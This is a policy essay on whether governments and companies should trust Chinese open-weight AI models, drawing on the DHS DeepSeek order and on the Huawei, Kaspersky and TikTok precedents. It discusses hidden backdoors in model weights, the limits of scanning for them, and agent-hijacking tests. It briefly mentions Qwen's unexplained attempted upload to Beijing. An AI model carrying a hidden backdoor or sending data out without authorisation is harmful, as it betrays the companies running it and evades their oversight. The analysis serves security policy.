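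Most of the department's stated reasons apply only to DeepSeek's app and its own service, such as the location of its servers in China, the personal details it collects from users, and flaws in its iPhone app. Domestic hosting would address these objections, but not the department's concern that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order applies the same remedy to these two different risks, and the evidence that Bot Mutiny describes is stronger for the risk from the app and service than for the risk from the models.

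Agencies can ask for an exception if removal would interfere with essential work. The order doesn't cover national security systems or restrict private companies, so Airbnb, for example, could still run DeepSeek's weights. A bill from John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, would go further and ban federal systems from running any AI model from a country the US classes as a foreign adversary, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

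## Whether the developer's country should decide

Hosting a model domestically doesn't change its weights, and nobody can check those completely, so the buyer still has to decide how far to trust the people who trained it. The developer's country is easy to look up, and governments increasingly treat it as the deciding fact. Whether they should depends on what the country is evidence of.

### Law, motive, record and the cost of being caught

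China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and a Chinese developer would have few ways to contest such an order or tell anyone about it. American companies have more ways to do both. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused in public and challenged the order, and the government dropped the case when the FBI found another way to unlock the phone.

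Chinese officials already take an interest in what developers release. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference on 17 July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing overseas access to their best models. The Wire China adds that the options went as far as barring public release. This shows that the state can influence whether weights are released, but it doesn't show that the state influences what they contain.

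The Chinese state has an obvious motive for a backdoor, since coding agents work inside companies that its intelligence services would like to enter. It also has a motive to keep the weights clean. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps developers improve them, which leads to more adoption.

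The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the strategy as low-cost exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". If Beijing wants the world to depend on Chinese models, the discovery of a backdoor would badly damage that plan. The committees see the dependence itself as a threat, and they may well be right, but seeking it gives developers a reason to avoid sabotage, at least until customers find it hard to leave.

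The Chinese state has a worse record than Chinese AI developers. In 2020 US prosecutors charged members of a Chinese hacking group, APT41, with altering software companies' products to hack their customers. Nobody has confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese developer's official weights. The House committees also found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek's models, according to Prokerala. That is weak evidence about DeepSeek, because anyone can download its weights. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama, and few people took this as a reason to distrust Meta.

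Hiding a backdoor in open weights is unusually risky for a developer. Everyone who downloads the file gets a permanent copy of the evidence, which someone may examine years later with better scanners, whereas a hosting company can alter one answer without leaving a trace. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business abroad, has much more to lose from being caught than an anonymous uploader. But this risk deters only behaviour that people would recognise as deliberate. Cohere, for example, couldn't tell whether Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing was deliberate.

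It can also be unclear which country a model comes from. Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2 on a Chinese base model. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. If so, K3 learned some of its behaviour from an American model. A rule based on origin would need to define how much further training, if any, changes a model's country of origin.

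### The same problem with American models

A company in Brazil or Germany can't fully check an American model's weights either, and American intelligence agencies have secretly compromised encryption before. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. In 2013 the press reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. The suspected target was a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US standards agency withdrew the following year.

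Crypto AG is a difficult case for anyone who judges a supplier by its country. Its customers presumably found it reassuring that the company was Swiss, but they could not tell from that who owned it.

American companies can turn to independent courts and a free press, which makes a secret order riskier for the government that gives it. But this protection is incomplete. Leaks and journalists exposed the cases above, one of them decades late, and foreigners have weaker rights against American surveillance than Americans do.

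A country's motive to harm a user also depends on who the user is. A Taiwanese ministry has much more to fear from Beijing than from Washington, while an Iranian company might reasonably conclude the opposite. No model's origin is therefore safe or unsafe for everyone. A user who distrusts both countries could choose a fully open model such as Apertus, though it would probably be less capable, or have models from rival countries review each other's code. Developers in rival countries are unlikely to have planted the same flaw on purpose, but both models could still miss a flaw.

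### Huawei and the code that reviewers couldn't match

Governments have faced this problem before with products that are easier to inspect. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre, but the centre's staff had British security clearance and could read Huawei's source code, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw their work.

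Reading the code was useful only if British networks were running software built from it. The reviewers therefore tried to reproduce the files Huawei shipped by building the products themselves, a test known as binary equivalence. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work reliably. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could not be confident the reviewed code was the code in use.

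The board's 2019 report was harsher, offering only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The reviewers had told British phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which made it very hard to fix a flaw everywhere. But the NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

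The inspections found flaws that phone companies could act on, but no sabotage. In January 2020 the government let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. It reversed this in July, banning new purchases from the end of the year and ordering companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. New US sanctions had cut Huawei off from American chip technology, and the NCSC thought it could no longer vouch for products made with substitutes. Ministers estimated that the restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

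Unlike the Banbury reviewers, a company that downloads Kimi K3 has the exact file that will run. But it has no readable source code to compare with that file, so it can't do the part of the job the reviewers did well.

The House committees use Huawei as a warning about delay. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment years after the first official warning. Even that may not have been enough, since DiMolfetta (2026), in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*, reports that Chinese telecoms companies had kept footholds in American networks. The committees argue that the problem will be worse with AI models because they are harder to trace. That is true, but a known model can be much easier to replace than a radio mast, as DoorDash's answers to the committees suggest.

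### Kaspersky's open code and Swiss servers

The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017. Kaspersky responded by offering much of what people now recommend for AI. It opened a centre in Zurich where governments and customers could examine its source code and updates, and moved the processing of many foreign customers' data from Russia to Switzerland.

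The US Commerce Department prohibited its products anyway in June 2024. According to Just Security, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to users' systems, so the risk was unacceptable however well the product performed. The Swiss measures could make misconduct easier to detect, but they did not free the company or its Russian staff from Russian law. Antivirus companies also update their software constantly, so a review covers only the version the reviewers saw.

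Kaspersky inadvertently demonstrated this power as it left the American market. In September 2024, its software removed itself from many customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some said they received no warning.

Commerce's reasoning applies less well to a stored copy of a model, which has no privileges of its own and doesn't update itself. It applies better when a company gives an agent broad permissions and installs every new version.

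### TikTok's US data plan

TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, went further than Kaspersky. Under a plan called Project Texas, which TikTok said had cost more than $1.5 billion, an American subsidiary would control US users' data on servers run by Oracle. Oracle would also inspect the source code and build the app from it, which would have dealt with the matching problem at Banbury.

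American officials were not satisfied. They told a federal appeals court that the code was two billion lines long, that Oracle would need three years to review it, and that ByteDance kept changing it. Some data would still have gone to China under the plan, and the government didn't trust ByteDance to keep its promises. ByteDance had admitted in 2022 that employees had used TikTok data to try to identify journalists' sources.

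Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. TikTok sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the data the app collected. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while his administration arranged a deal. In January 2026 a joint venture took over. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture is responsible for US users' data and retrains the recommendation algorithm on it, but licenses that algorithm from ByteDance.

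The administration therefore accepted TikTok's Chinese algorithm once an American-led company controlled and retrained it. Airbnb's arrangement with Qwen already looks similar, and Alibaba holds no stake in it. The comparison is limited because the TikTok deal was partly a political bargain, and an agent can run commands while a recommendation algorithm chooses videos. Still, a government that accepts the joint venture as secure needs a further argument to reject a model solely because a Chinese developer first trained it.

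### What the House committees propose

The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the joint report on 20 November. According to Smalley, the report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want systematic testing of Chinese models, an AI bill of materials and a national effort to build American open-weight models. These summaries don't mention a general ban on private use.

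Limiting the exclusion to high-risk uses makes sense even if nobody knows how likely a backdoor is. Suppose a company would lose *L* if its model sabotaged it, and that avoiding Chinese models costs *S* a year. If all else is equal, avoiding them is worthwhile when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* > *S*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly chances of sabotage with the Chinese model and with its replacement. If *S* is $1 million and a software company stands to lose $20 million, the Chinese model would have to be at least five percentage points more likely to sabotage it. For a power company that could lose $10 billion, a difference of one in 10,000 would be enough. No test can measure a difference that small, so the power company has to rely on its judgement of the developer and the state behind it.

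A government also has to consider that one backdoor in a popular model could harm thousands of companies at once. A company would not count the others' losses, which helps explain why Airbnb and the committees can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

Several of the committees' reasons have little to do with whether a model is secure for its user. The committees accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through fraudulent accounts. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Both are serious, but an American company wouldn't protect Korean banks by giving up Qwen.

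### Testing before restricting

Two other proposals start from testing and minimum standards. Just Security's August article argues against both an immediate ban and inaction. It recommends that CAISI publish tests of new Chinese models within days, with a budget of about $60 million a year. The government would then turn the results into standards for any model, American or foreign. Cloud companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and federal purchasing rules would follow. The Commerce Department could then restrict particular developers, models or uses, and would have the evidence to defend its decision in court.

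In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Fedasiuk proposes minimum safety scores for models that American cloud companies distribute. He would also require AI services to disclose where they process users' data. He argues that a ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable because dozens of sites offer copies, and that it would also cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services.

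Just Security lists the presence of backdoors among the things that are "measurable", and says a model that passed the standards would be considered safe. But Fedasiuk says no certification can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor, and the scanning experiments support this view. A standard could set a sensible limit on agent hijacking, which testers can measure, but passing it would not show that a model has no hidden behaviour.

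Just Security also cites the Kaspersky ban as a precedent for restrictions that follow testing. But Commerce banned Kaspersky regardless of how its products performed, so that precedent would allow a ban on a developer whose models had passed every test. The article's other precedent, the 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles, fits the proposal better because it covers a category of technology, which test results could help define.

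There is a similar tension in *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It attributes the most significant risks of Chinese AI to China's political system, but its six recommendations are mostly about testing and sharing information, and none is a ban. One recommendation is that the government publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a model's release. That is enough time for a standard set of hijacking tests, but hardly enough for a serious search for backdoors.

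### The defence of open models, and China's objections

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, so it gains when the models are popular, whichever country they come from. Technology companies published a letter on open-weight models on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. Just Security criticises the letter for not mentioning China. A buyer can learn from a general case for open models why inspection and local control are valuable, but not anything about a particular developer's training run.

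Chinese officials deny that the country's companies spy for the state. When several countries restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, the foreign ministry said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and accused other governments of using national security to politicise trade. Users can't verify this denial, which covers data collection but doesn't address backdoors.

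China judges American products by their origin too. In 2023, after a security review, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied installing any. Both governments seem to think a rival's products can be too risky even when nobody has published proof of sabotage.

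### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much a country should pay to avoid depending on a rival, and partly about facts, where better evidence could narrow it.

One question is whether Chinese models tend to be less secure. Just Security's claim that no Chinese model would come close to passing its proposed standards is too broad for agent hijacking, since CAISI's public attacks all failed against GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. If weak security mostly reflects how little effort a developer has put into it, the gap could close within a few model releases, and the developer's country would be a poor substitute for testing the model.

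Another question is whether Beijing could use customers' dependence against them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* warns that access could end at any time. The risk is real for future versions and for companies that rent the developer's service, but much smaller for a company that has stored the weights.

People also disagree about whether there is a good replacement for the Chinese models. The House committees concede that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance together. If the committees are right, restricting the Chinese models would push some companies towards closed American models, which those companies can't inspect or run themselves. A strong American open-weight model would make *S* in the calculation above much smaller, so excluding the Chinese models would be reasonable for many more uses.

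### What has become law

Federal restrictions so far mostly concern the government's own systems.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| State orders in Virginia, Texas and New York | In force since early 2025 | DeepSeek on state government devices |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Law since December 2025 | DeepSeek's AI on Pentagon systems |
| DHS order | Issued in July 2026, published in October | DeepSeek products in civilian agencies, including products built on them |
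| No Adversarial AI Act | Not passed by 19 October 2026 | AI from any foreign adversary in federal agencies |
| Bill to promote American open models | Advancing in September 2026 | Publicity about the risks of Chinese models, with no ban reported |
| House committees' exclusion | Recommended in November 2026 | Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure |

One of the state orders goes beyond employees' phones and bars anyone from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

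The DHS order against DeepSeek rests on a 2018 law that grew out of the department's 2017 directive against Kaspersky, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains. That law created a council of agencies to recommend which suppliers the government should exclude. The first order under it concerned Acronis, a Swiss company, so the law can apply to suppliers based outside rival countries. DHS signed the DeepSeek order on 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny, and cited the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence". Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, notes that the order was not published until October.

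As introduced, Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would let agencies use models from foreign adversaries only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, MeriTalk reports. SecurityWeek mentions exceptions for research and counterterrorism. The research exception matters for security because government testers need to run Chinese models to find their flaws.

Congress is also considering the opposite approach of making American models more attractive. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote them while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. None of these measures stops the software company from using Kimi for its own commercial work. If Congress adopted the committees' proposal and the company won a federal contract, the company would have to reconsider, and to comply it would need to know which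 of its tools contained a Chinese model.
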